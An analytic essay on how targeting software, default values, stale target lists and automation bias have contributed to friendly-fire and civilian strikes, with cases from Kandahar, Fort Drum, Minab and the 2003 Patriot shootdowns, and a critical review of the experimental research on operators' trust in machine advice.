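On 5 December 2001, American special forces and their Afghan allies were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. A US airman on the ground changed the batteries in a GPS unit while preparing to call in a strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, the unit automatically displayed its own location after a battery change. Instead of re-entering the target's coordinates, the airman radioed in the Americans' position. A B-52 bomber then dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb. The Pentagon's account from that day, *Defense Department Report, December 5*, lists three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters killed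 and 19 American soldiers wounded.

Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'* gives a slightly different account, in which the GPS unit itself sent the new aim point to the bomber. If the airman read the coordinates aloud, someone might have recognised them, but a direct data link would have removed that chance.

Reading the coordinates back would probably not have helped, because the bomber's crew would have repeated the wrong numbers correctly, but plotting them might have. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) describes the firing chart, on which artillery crews can mark batteries, targets, observers and boundaries. A target plotted on top of its own observer would look wrong at once. Software can make the same comparison for every mission, so automation can keep and even strengthen this check if the system has the observer's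 current position.

An adjusting round would also have revealed the error, but it would have landed beside the observer. Crews have little reason to fire adjusting rounds when their system receives precise coordinates from a sensor.

Sensors can also get a location wrong. In The Mighty Ninth's *ARTILLERY INCIDENT REPORTS*, a collection kept by veterans, an officer recalls giving permission to fire "over some objections". Some of the shells landed in a refugee camp. The officer largely blames the wrong location on a counter-mortar radar, which tracks shells in flight to work out where they came from. The officer had trusted the radar's position despite the objections to the mission.

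### Fort Drum and the danger of default values

A default is the value a program uses when nobody enters one. It can be more dangerous than an empty field, because the program still completes the calculation and the result looks normal.

The usual example is a training accident at Fort Drum, New York, on 20 March 2002. Two high-explosive howitzer shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target and exploded near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. Associated Press (2002) reported that one soldier had died and 14 were injured, and that the soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of the target area. A second soldier died that night, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*.

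The accident is often blamed on a data-entry error, in which the crew left the target's altitude at the software's default. The news reports from that week appeared while the Army was still investigating and do not confirm this explanation, so it should be treated as reported but not established.

It is at least physically possible that a default altitude caused the mile-and-a-half miss at Fort Drum. A shell comes down at an angle, so if the altitude in the computer is lower than the real ground, the shell lands short. The shortfall is roughly the altitude error divided by the tangent of the angle of descent. Fort Drum is about 200 metres above sea level. If the default was zero, a shell descending at 45 degrees would land 200 metres short, and one descending at 20 degrees would land about 550 metres short. To land a mile and a half short, it would have to descend at only about 5 degrees.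 Howitzers can fire on paths that flat at short range, but on a steeper path the default would explain only part of the error.

Crews working by hand could also forget the altitude. But the standard tables in the Army's 1996 manual assume that the gun and target are at the same height, and the crew then corrects for any difference. On fairly level ground, a crew that forgot the correction would still be nearly right. A default of sea level would be wrong by the full height of the ground, so forgetting the altitude was less dangerous with the older method in this respect.

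Crews could also catch a bad entry by repeating the calculation by hand. The U.S. Army's *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* describes soldiers learning to switch to charts, plotting pins and protractors when jamming or a breakdown disables their computers. Crews won't catch a wrong altitude with this manual backup unless they also use it while the computer appears to be working.

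Better software could require users to enter an altitude before it calculates, or take the altitude from a digital map. The Army has tried to make AFATDS easier to use, and soldiers at Fort Drum tested a new version in July 2024. In the U.S. Army's *AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE*, an engineer who studies how soldiers use the system says they have less to remember with a simpler design. That should help with forgotten entries, though designers can also simplify a screen by hiding the values the software has filled in.

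Public records don't show whether computers have made such accidents more or less common. Deseret News reported that in 1989, before AFATDS existed, a howitzer shell overshot its target area in Oklahoma and killed three soldiers. As of October 2001, the Marine Corps still had no central method for examining artillery accidents, according to the Department of War. Units corrected problems locally, and the rest of the Corps never applied their solutions.

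### After the target has left

A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second, or 36 kilometres an hour, travels 1,200 metres in two minutes. If an observer reports its position correctly and the shells arrive two minutes later, they will hit the place it has left and anyone who has arrived there since.

A moving target can leave the aim point between the last observation and the impact. This delay includes the time to send and approve the report, load the gun and wait for the shell to land. Suppose preparation takes 80 seconds and the shell's flight takes 40. Software that cuts preparation to 10 seconds reduces the total delay from 120 seconds to 50, but a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second still moves 500 metres in that time. Aiming ahead of the vehicle helps only if it stays on the same road at the same speed.

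A faster targeting chain is most useful against a target that stops for a few minutes and then leaves, such as a rocket launcher. The table compares two chains, counting the full time from the last observation to impact.

| Target | After 20 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moving steadily at 10 metres a second | 12 kilometres away | 1.8 kilometres away |
| Launcher that leaves after 5 minutes | Gone | Still there |
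| Building | Still there | Still there |

Saving 17 minutes doesn't make a strike on the building more accurate, because the building doesn't move, and it leaves less time to find out who is inside. Speed may still matter for other reasons, for example if enemy troops in the building are firing.

An observer who keeps watching the target can cancel the mission when the target drives off or a bus stops beside it. Automation keeps this check if a drone stays overhead and somebody watches the video until the shells land, but not if the target came from a single satellite image. If the image was 40 minutes old when the software received it, and the software turned it into a fire mission in two minutes, the army can truthfully describe this as a two-minute process, but the information is 42 minutes old. Claims that a network makes targeting ten times faster usually leave out the age of the image.

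The software needs to keep the time of the observation with the coordinates. If each system that relays the report replaces that time with its own, an old sighting will look new to the officer who approves the shot.

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, has argued for slowing down in some cases. Brookings describes his idea of "tactical patience", in which forces move an uncrewed machine closer for a better look and accept the risk that it will be destroyed. For artillery, this could mean sending a drone back over the target before firing. In an extra 30 seconds, the moving vehicle would travel another 300 metres, but the delay would not affect the aim at the building.

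### One target counted twice

If a drone and a ground radar both detect the same truck, the positions they report will differ slightly, and software has to decide whether there is one truck or two. A simple program might merge any two reports within a set distance of each other.

No single distance works well for deciding whether two sensor reports describe the same target. If each sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 50 metres both north-south and east-west, a program that merges reports less than 100 metres apart would count a parked truck twice about 37 per cent of the time. A limit of 200 metres would reduce this to about 2 per cent, but the program would then merge separate trucks parked 60 metres apart. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 300 metres between reports made 30 seconds apart, and will usually be counted twice unless the program allows for its movement.

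Duplicate reports of the same target can waste ammunition. More seriously, the guns may fire again at a truck they have already destroyed, after medics or passers-by have reached it. Duplicates can also make weak evidence look strong. If two headquarters forward the same drone image, an officer may see two reports of a rocket launcher and think that one confirms the other.

Before automation, staff who plotted two reports on a chart could ask the observers whether they were looking at the same thing. This was slow and became impractical with hundreds of reports an hour. Software handles that volume much better and can compare target types and times as well as positions. Staff can still check with the observers, but only if the system keeps each report's original source and flags doubtful matches for a person to resolve. Little public evidence shows how often duplicate reports lead to a second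 attack.

### A civilian or friendly vehicle taken for an enemy

An observer who watches a vehicle for several minutes can see where it goes, who gets out and whether anyone is armed. Recognition software may have only one image, and it labels the type of vehicle but not whose it is. An analyst can still check these things by looking at more footage before accepting the target, but not by only confirming that the highlighted object is a truck.

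Software can contribute to a wrong strike without mislabelling anything. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes a helicopter attack in Syria in 2019. American forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. The software, Maven, detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends home from work. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm.

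The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so there is no agreed finding that the victims were civilians. Shabibi does not report that Maven labelled the vehicle hostile. In Shabibi's account, the software found a real vehicle and a person decided to attack it. But if Maven had missed it too, the helicopters would probably not have fired.

When software finds more objects, people have more decisions to make about whose they are, and may approve more attacks on civilians even if their error rate stays the same. Suppose people working without software find 40 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly approve attacks on 5 per cent of them, which is two. If software finds 100 and people judge them equally well, they will wrongly approve attacks on five.

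The evidence on whether this happens across a whole campaign is weak. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. American strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia increased after Maven arrived in December 2017. However, Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that changes in policy also contributed. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the policy changes. The data contradict confident claims that the software made strikes safer, but they don't show that it caused the deaths.

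### Friendly troops missing from the map

AFATDS checks every mission against its database of boundaries and restrictions, but it can only protect friendly units that someone has entered. On the screen, ground where a friendly unit has failed to report looks the same as ground with no friendly troops.

Paper maps had the same weakness. Forward observers in the older chain partly made up for it, because they often moved with the infantry and knew roughly where the nearest platoons were. When a satellite or a distant drone finds the target, there may be nobody in the chain who knows this. Before firing, an army can restore the check by asking the unit responsible for that ground, but this takes time and a working radio.

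Gun crews could also object. In one incident during the Vietnam War, a radar indicated incoming shells, and American batteries were ordered to aim at a suspected mortar. They challenged the mission because the target was in a no-fire zone. Two minutes later, the division's artillery commander decided to fire anyway. The batteries fired 34 rounds, which landed in and around a friendly installation, killing 12 people and wounding 40.

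The objection came from crews who knew what the no-fire zone meant. A crew that receives only a direction, an elevation and an order to fire can't make that objection, so an army that sends missions straight to the guns loses one set of people who might object. Software would also have flagged the no-fire zone, and a commander could have overruled the warning just as quickly.

### Old entries on a target list

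Target lists can be out of date even when the targets don't move. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. This is the most closely examined recent case of a wrong strike that people have linked to targeting software, though it was not an artillery strike. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

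By July, the US administration had neither directly accepted blame for the strike nor formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Associated Press, 2026). The accounts of what went wrong therefore come mostly from unnamed officials, and they support some claims better than others.

- **The United States was responsible.** The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports this as the conclusion of a preliminary inquiry.
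- **Old intelligence was at least part of the cause.** Sources told reporters that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent.
- **People ignored warnings.** This is an allegation. Three sources told CNN that staff had disregarded repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings reportedly appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.
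- **AI chose the school.** No published finding establishes this. The New York Times reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It adds that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

If the allegation about warnings is true, the software still included the check that mattered, and people overrode it. In that case, requiring someone to look at a site again before any attack would have been more useful than better image recognition.

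The New York Times also suggests that the entry may have been old because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated more on Iran's missiles and on other countries. The navy became a priority target when the war began. A program can move a whole category of sites up a list in seconds, but this does not update the information about each site, which dates from the last time an analyst examined it.

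The pace of the campaign left little time to recheck targets during the fighting. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. Former officials said the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. But analysts could have done much of the checking of fixed sites before the war. If each recheck took half an hour, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for nine people.

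As of late 2026, no public inquiry has determined how much the software contributed to a wrong artillery strike. Investigators would need to know what the program recommended, what information it used, what the operator saw and what the operator would probably have done without the program. No public account of Minab or the Syrian attack contains all of this.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic check could catch old entries that tired analysts miss, especially if it compares each site with new images. But if it uses the same outdated records as the target list, it will confirm the old entries.

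## What operators do with a machine's recommendation

A rule that a person must approve each target helps only if that person sometimes refuses, and does so mainly when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people judge when to reject a machine's advice, usually with students or members of the public as subjects. The US Army investigated why its Patriot crews in 2003 trusted the computer when it was wrong.

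### Omission, commission and two other failures

Automation bias takes two main forms, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call errors of omission and errors of commission in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act on a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation.

Following a machine's wrong recommendation, or missing something it failed to flag, counts as bias only if the operator had other evidence. The Patriot crews at Dhahran in 1991 were not showing bias when they did nothing about a Scud that their computer never showed them, because they had no other sign of it on their screens. If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time and an operator can see only its label, the operator will follow it into a mistake one time in 20 while behaving reasonably. To detect bias,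 an experimenter has to give people a way to check the machine and then see whether they use it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites the psychologists Mosier and Skitka on the underlying habit: people who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts them.

Operators can also stop paying attention. This lapse of vigilance can make them miss a correct alarm as well as a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who tested its Autopilot driving software in 2016. McNeill praised the system but admitted driving past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

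Undue distrust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias: the operator rejects a correct recommendation despite good reason to believe it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

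| Failure | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Error of omission | Raises no alarm about a real threat | Treats the silence as an all-clear, despite other signs |
| Error of commission | Labels a friendly jet as a missile | Fires, despite evidence against the label |
| Lapse of vigilance | Raises a correct alarm | Notices it too late or not at all |
| Undue distrust | Correctly labels an airliner as civilian | Overrules the label and fires |

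These failures need different remedies. Telling crews to doubt the machine may reduce errors of commission, but it could also make them reject good advice, and it won't keep them alert.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and got feedback on their answers. In the next ten rounds, they had only 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

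After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers said came from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

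Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the rate depended partly on how much they knew about AI. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know a little about AI and trust it more than people who know nothing. They argue that only people who know a lot see its limits.

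People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changing answers by less than two percentage points.

Half of the advice was right, though, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine when they can't do the task well themselves than of how a competent operator reacts when the machine contradicts them.

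### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

Across all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. By this estimate, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12 despite having the evidence against it in front of them.

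Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that undue distrust was more common than automation bias and that the cadets' training had not reduced it. But the figure is probably inflated, because the researchers counted anyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice, apparently including people who already agreed with it. They say they analysed only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 such trials, and the analysis contains 516.

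If about half of those 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, many of them had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of undue distrust, but this problem does not affect its finding about wrong advice.

The cadets were also better at the task, averaging 77 per cent in practice compared with 52 per cent for the public. They were more sceptical of AI, too. More cadets disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

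The result is moderately encouraging for trained crews, because the cadets, who are future officers, seem able to resist some bad advice. But the test left out some of the hardest parts of combat. A cadet saw a picture of the aircraft, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has already chosen. Cadets could also reject a warning without risking being killed by a missile. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had to stay alert through a long, quiet shift. The test also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could reconsider their answers only after receiving advice.

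### When a good aid is wrong

Nurses face a similar problem when software tells them which patients are in danger. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes they saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both.

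When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better than without it, but when the predictions were most misleading, the ratings did so 96 to 120 per cent worse. For example, if participants rated emergencies 4 points higher on average without the AI, the most accurate predictions would widen that gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The most misleading would almost eliminate the gap, or even reverse it so that participants worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

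The AI struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own, but participants got those cases wrong when they saw the AI's misleading prediction. Adding notes about the relevant data to the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the patient's data. They don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

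An average score could easily hide the harm done by misleading predictions. If we take the middle of each range, an AI that was accurate in nine cases out of ten and misleading in the tenth would still improve participants' judgement by about 43 per cent overall. This estimate is rough, because the ranges describe the AI's best and worst predictions. Similarly, air-defence software could help crews on nearly every track but mislead them about the one friendly jet that looks like a missile.

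The experiment is useful for judging trained crews because its participants were learning or doing skilled work and had real evidence to compare with the AI's prediction. However, nearly all of them were students, and the cases they reviewed were old, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. The researchers are also promoting their own method of testing people and AI together, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary tests miss something.

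Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that people rarely see a good aid fail. If a machine mislabels one track in 1,000, a crew that has handled 200 tracks has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen a mistake. Such a crew would not know from experience what a mistake looks like.

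A more reliable aid can be the better choice even if operators follow a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose one aid is right 80 per cent of the time and operators follow half of its mistakes, while another is right 98 per cent of the time and operators follow nine-tenths of its mistakes. If operators always accept correct advice, they will make ten errors per hundred decisions with the first aid and fewer than two with the second. But planners may wrongly count on operators to catch the second aid's few mistakes, when operators have learned from experience that checking it is a waste of time.

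### A day of boredom and a minute of panic

Major General Michael Vane, the Fort Bliss commander who requested the study of Patriot crews, asked in a 2004 email how to make the crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes Vane describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Vigilance research cited by Hawley and colleagues shows that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Designers sometimes make operators write a log to keep them alert, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean. Telling a crew to concentrate harder is also unlikely to help much, because the difficulty comes more from the task than from the person's attitude.

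Hawley interprets the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to work out what is going on. People who have been controlling a system themselves already know which tracks have appeared, where they came from and what has changed, but people who have only been monitoring it may have to piece this together after the alarm. Those monitoring are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take the right action, and over months they also lose the skill of doing the job by hand.

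The Patriot crew's mistake in shooting down the Tornado is closer to an error of commission, though they had little evidence that the missile label was wrong. A lapse of vigilance probably didn't cause the loss, because watching the screen more carefully would only have shown them the same missile symbol.

### The Army laboratory's explanation of the 2003 losses

Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such losses were almost inevitable. Other investigators had already examined the crews' actions in detail. Vane's question led to the Patriot Vigilance project at the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley and other staff spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate.

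The project's explanation starts with the design. Engineers gave the computer the work it could do and expected the operators to "take care of" the rest, which included noticing when the computer had misclassified a track. Nobody gave much thought to what this remaining work was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, or how it would affect the reliability of the whole system.

Hawley and colleagues describe two ways in which the duties that automation leaves to an operator can become unreasonable. The operator may have too much or too little to do, or the duties may be so unrelated that it is hard to form a mental picture of how the system works and predict what it will do next. The second problem is easier to miss because the operator's workload can still look acceptable.

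Crews might have coped better if someone had told them about the classification faults that the Army's own tests had revealed. They thought the system didn't make such mistakes, so they had little reason to check its labels.

Patriot operators' training gave them little practice in questioning the computer's recommendations. It taught air battles as routines to master, much like setting up the equipment or packing it for a move. Hawley and colleagues explain what was missing with a distinction by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Some actions are automatic skills, such as typing a command. Others follow a stored rule, such as firing in self-defence at a track that the computer labels as an anti-radiation missile. When no rule fits, a person has to reason from an understanding of the situation. Drills can teach skills and rules, but deciding that a rule doesn't apply to the track on the screen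 requires reasoning.

The Army also measured crews by how well they performed the drills. The crews passed, so they and their commanders believed they were ready for combat. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for people becoming so good at their routines that the routines restrict them in battle.

Experienced operators might have recognised an unusual case anyway, but the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned about a related problem in 1987. As Hawley and colleagues summarise it, automated systems may work well at first because their supervisors learned the job by hand, but the next generation of supervisors will not have those skills.

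The last factor is the culture that grew after Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. Hawley says it encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Trusting the system had been a private habit, and now it became an official expectation. A soldier who hesitated over a missile symbol would have been going against the computer, the training and the unit's idea of a good crew.

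The explanation is persuasive because each problem it describes makes the next one worse. A design that depends on people catching errors needs crews who know about those errors, and crews with little experience need better training than others. But the explanation relies on classified inquiry reports that outsiders can't check, and it was developed after the events. The project had no comparison group of better-trained Patriot crews facing the same tracks, so it can't show that such a crew would have held fire.

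Patriot crews worked in the same culture when they engaged nine real ballistic missiles in 2003, apparently with success. For those targets, firing quickly and trusting the computer was right. Bias alone also doesn't explain the loss of the American F/A-18, because a commander's order to ready the launchers triggered a shot the commander had not intended.

Calling the losses "automation bias" can also put the blame on the wrong people. Kahn and colleagues point out that leaders are at fault if they write procedures that require operators to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Hawley takes a similar view of Patriot, whose operators did what the Army had trained them to do. The experiments differ mainly in that nobody had told the participants to accept the advice.

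### When it helps to trust the machine

In some jobs, people worsen a good machine's performance by interfering. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, they keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and a correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

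The example shows that human control is not always safer, but identifying aircraft is a different kind of task. A catapult launch follows much the same sequence each time, and a bad one is obvious within seconds. A Patriot crew faces objects that may be disguised as something else, and if a mislabelled aircraft flies away, the crew may never learn that the label was wrong.

People can also learn to use advice better. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who had done badly during practice benefited from knowing more about AI. When an algorithm's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, the change was an improvement about half the time among participants who knew least about AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time among those who knew most.

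AI Frontiers, by contrast, reports that neither years on the job nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The two findings may be compatible, because knowing about AI in general can make people more careful, but they still won't know which patients or aircraft a particular program gets wrong. Hawley and colleagues cite researchers who recommend teaching operators how reliable a system is, what causes its failures and in which situations they occur.

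What people are told about a machine's testing can also change how they use it. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so relying on the description did not help the cadets, although Kahn and colleagues treat their response to it as a sign of good judgement.

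Outside the laboratory, testing is normally some evidence of quality, so the cadets' instinct is sensible. But knowing which mistakes the tests revealed is more useful to a crew than a general assurance that the system has been tested.

The West Point experiment can't show whether people check more carefully when they must answer for their mistakes, because the cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, however many aircraft they misidentified. Patriot operators had far more at stake, including their own lives, and still made the error. Fear of blame could make crews more or less willing to fire, depending on whether they expect more trouble for letting a missile through or for shooting down a friendly aircraft.

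After a visible failure, distrust can become the greater danger. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments showing that people are slow to trust automation again once it has failed. Organisations can react this way too. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, there is often too little time to get this permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot crews fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. Fortunately for the troops they were protecting, no more ballistic missiles came.

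## Modes and displays that mislead the crew

Crews who are suspicious of the computer can still shoot down the wrong aircraft if they misjudge what the system will do next or misread its screens. In April 2003 an American officer gave an order meant to prepare a Patriot battery for a shot, and the battery fired. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship told their captain that an aircraft was descending, although their data showed it was climbing.

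### What a mode error is

A mode error occurs when an operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another, so their action has an effect they didn't intend. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. The person presses the keys they meant to press, so practising the keystrokes doesn't help.

A mode error can occur only when the same action has different effects in different modes and the operator is wrong about which mode is active. Designers can address the first condition with separate controls and the second by showing the mode where the operator is already looking.

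*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a similar confusion at sea. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode, in which several stations around the ship could take control. The crew lost track of which station was controlling which propeller. The captain habitually used this mode partly because some of the system's automated functions were hard to understand, but the mode removed built-in safeguards.

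Patriot commanders did something similar in 2003. The loss of the Tornado had given them good reason to distrust the automation, and they responded by using an unusual combination of settings.

### The order that fired the missiles

Commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before firing again. Semi-automatic mode would have provided one, but it gave crews too little help against ballistic missiles. So the batteries stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

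This meant that two settings together determined what would happen.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | Fires only if a person authorises it |
| Automatic | No shot | Fires unless a person stops it |

Readying the launchers moves a battery from the middle column to the right-hand one. In semi-automatic mode this only prepares the battery to fire, but in automatic mode it is an order to fire if the computer already has a target.

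On 2 April, in Hawley's account, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted the batteries prepared in case they had to shoot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

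The second look therefore depended on the director knowing that the next order was the decision to fire. Because the mode was set at the batteries and the order came from headquarters, the director could more easily lose track of the mode. Hawley doesn't say whether the director's screen showed it.

According to Hawley, the interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. He says the seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats this as only a possibility and writes that Army investigators still did not know why the missile hit the jet. He cites correspondence with Hawley for the seeker theory, so the two accounts are not independent support for it.

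An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, and the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias. The director had not expected a launch at all, which was also a reason not to step in quickly.

### Three accounts of the same shot

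CENTCOM released a summary of its investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary describes misidentification by two batteries and no mode error. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

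Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the Patriot battalion before the invasion, gave an earlier account in *Blue On Blue* (2004). It relies on unnamed sources for the shootdown itself, and matches Hawley's account on some points and CENTCOM's on others.

| | Hawley | CENTCOM's summary | Riggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the batteries were tracking | A missile that did not exist | The jet, mistaken for a missile | The jet, shown with a missile symbol |
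| What headquarters ordered | Launchers to ready | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to "operate" |
| How the launch happened | Automatically, against the director's intention | On the command centre's order | Automatically, before anyone could check the target's speed |

The accounts of the order may differ less than they seem to. Readying the launchers had the effect of an order to fire, so a short official summary could have described it as one. Hawley and Riggs both report an order about the launchers followed by an automatic launch, and Riggs's sources say the order in effect "cocked the gun". Both may have drawn on the same Army investigation, but together their accounts make a mode error the more likely explanation.

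It is harder to establish what the batteries were tracking. The Defense Science Board agreed with CENTCOM that the aircraft itself had been classified as a ballistic missile. That would explain the hit, because the computer would have sent the interceptor to the jet. A false track would explain it only if the jet happened to be near the empty point where the computer had placed a target.

Postol's theory that neighbouring Patriot radars created false tracks would partly reconcile the accounts, and Ding gives much the same explanation. Such a false track might well have been near the real jet. But nobody has shown that this happened to White, and the evidence may no longer exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

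CENTCOM's summary helps explain why nobody objected. The matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The operators treated the reports as independent, although the two batteries used the same kind of radar and software. The symbol also looked more credible than earlier false alarms, according to Riggs, because several batteries were tracking the object and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery.

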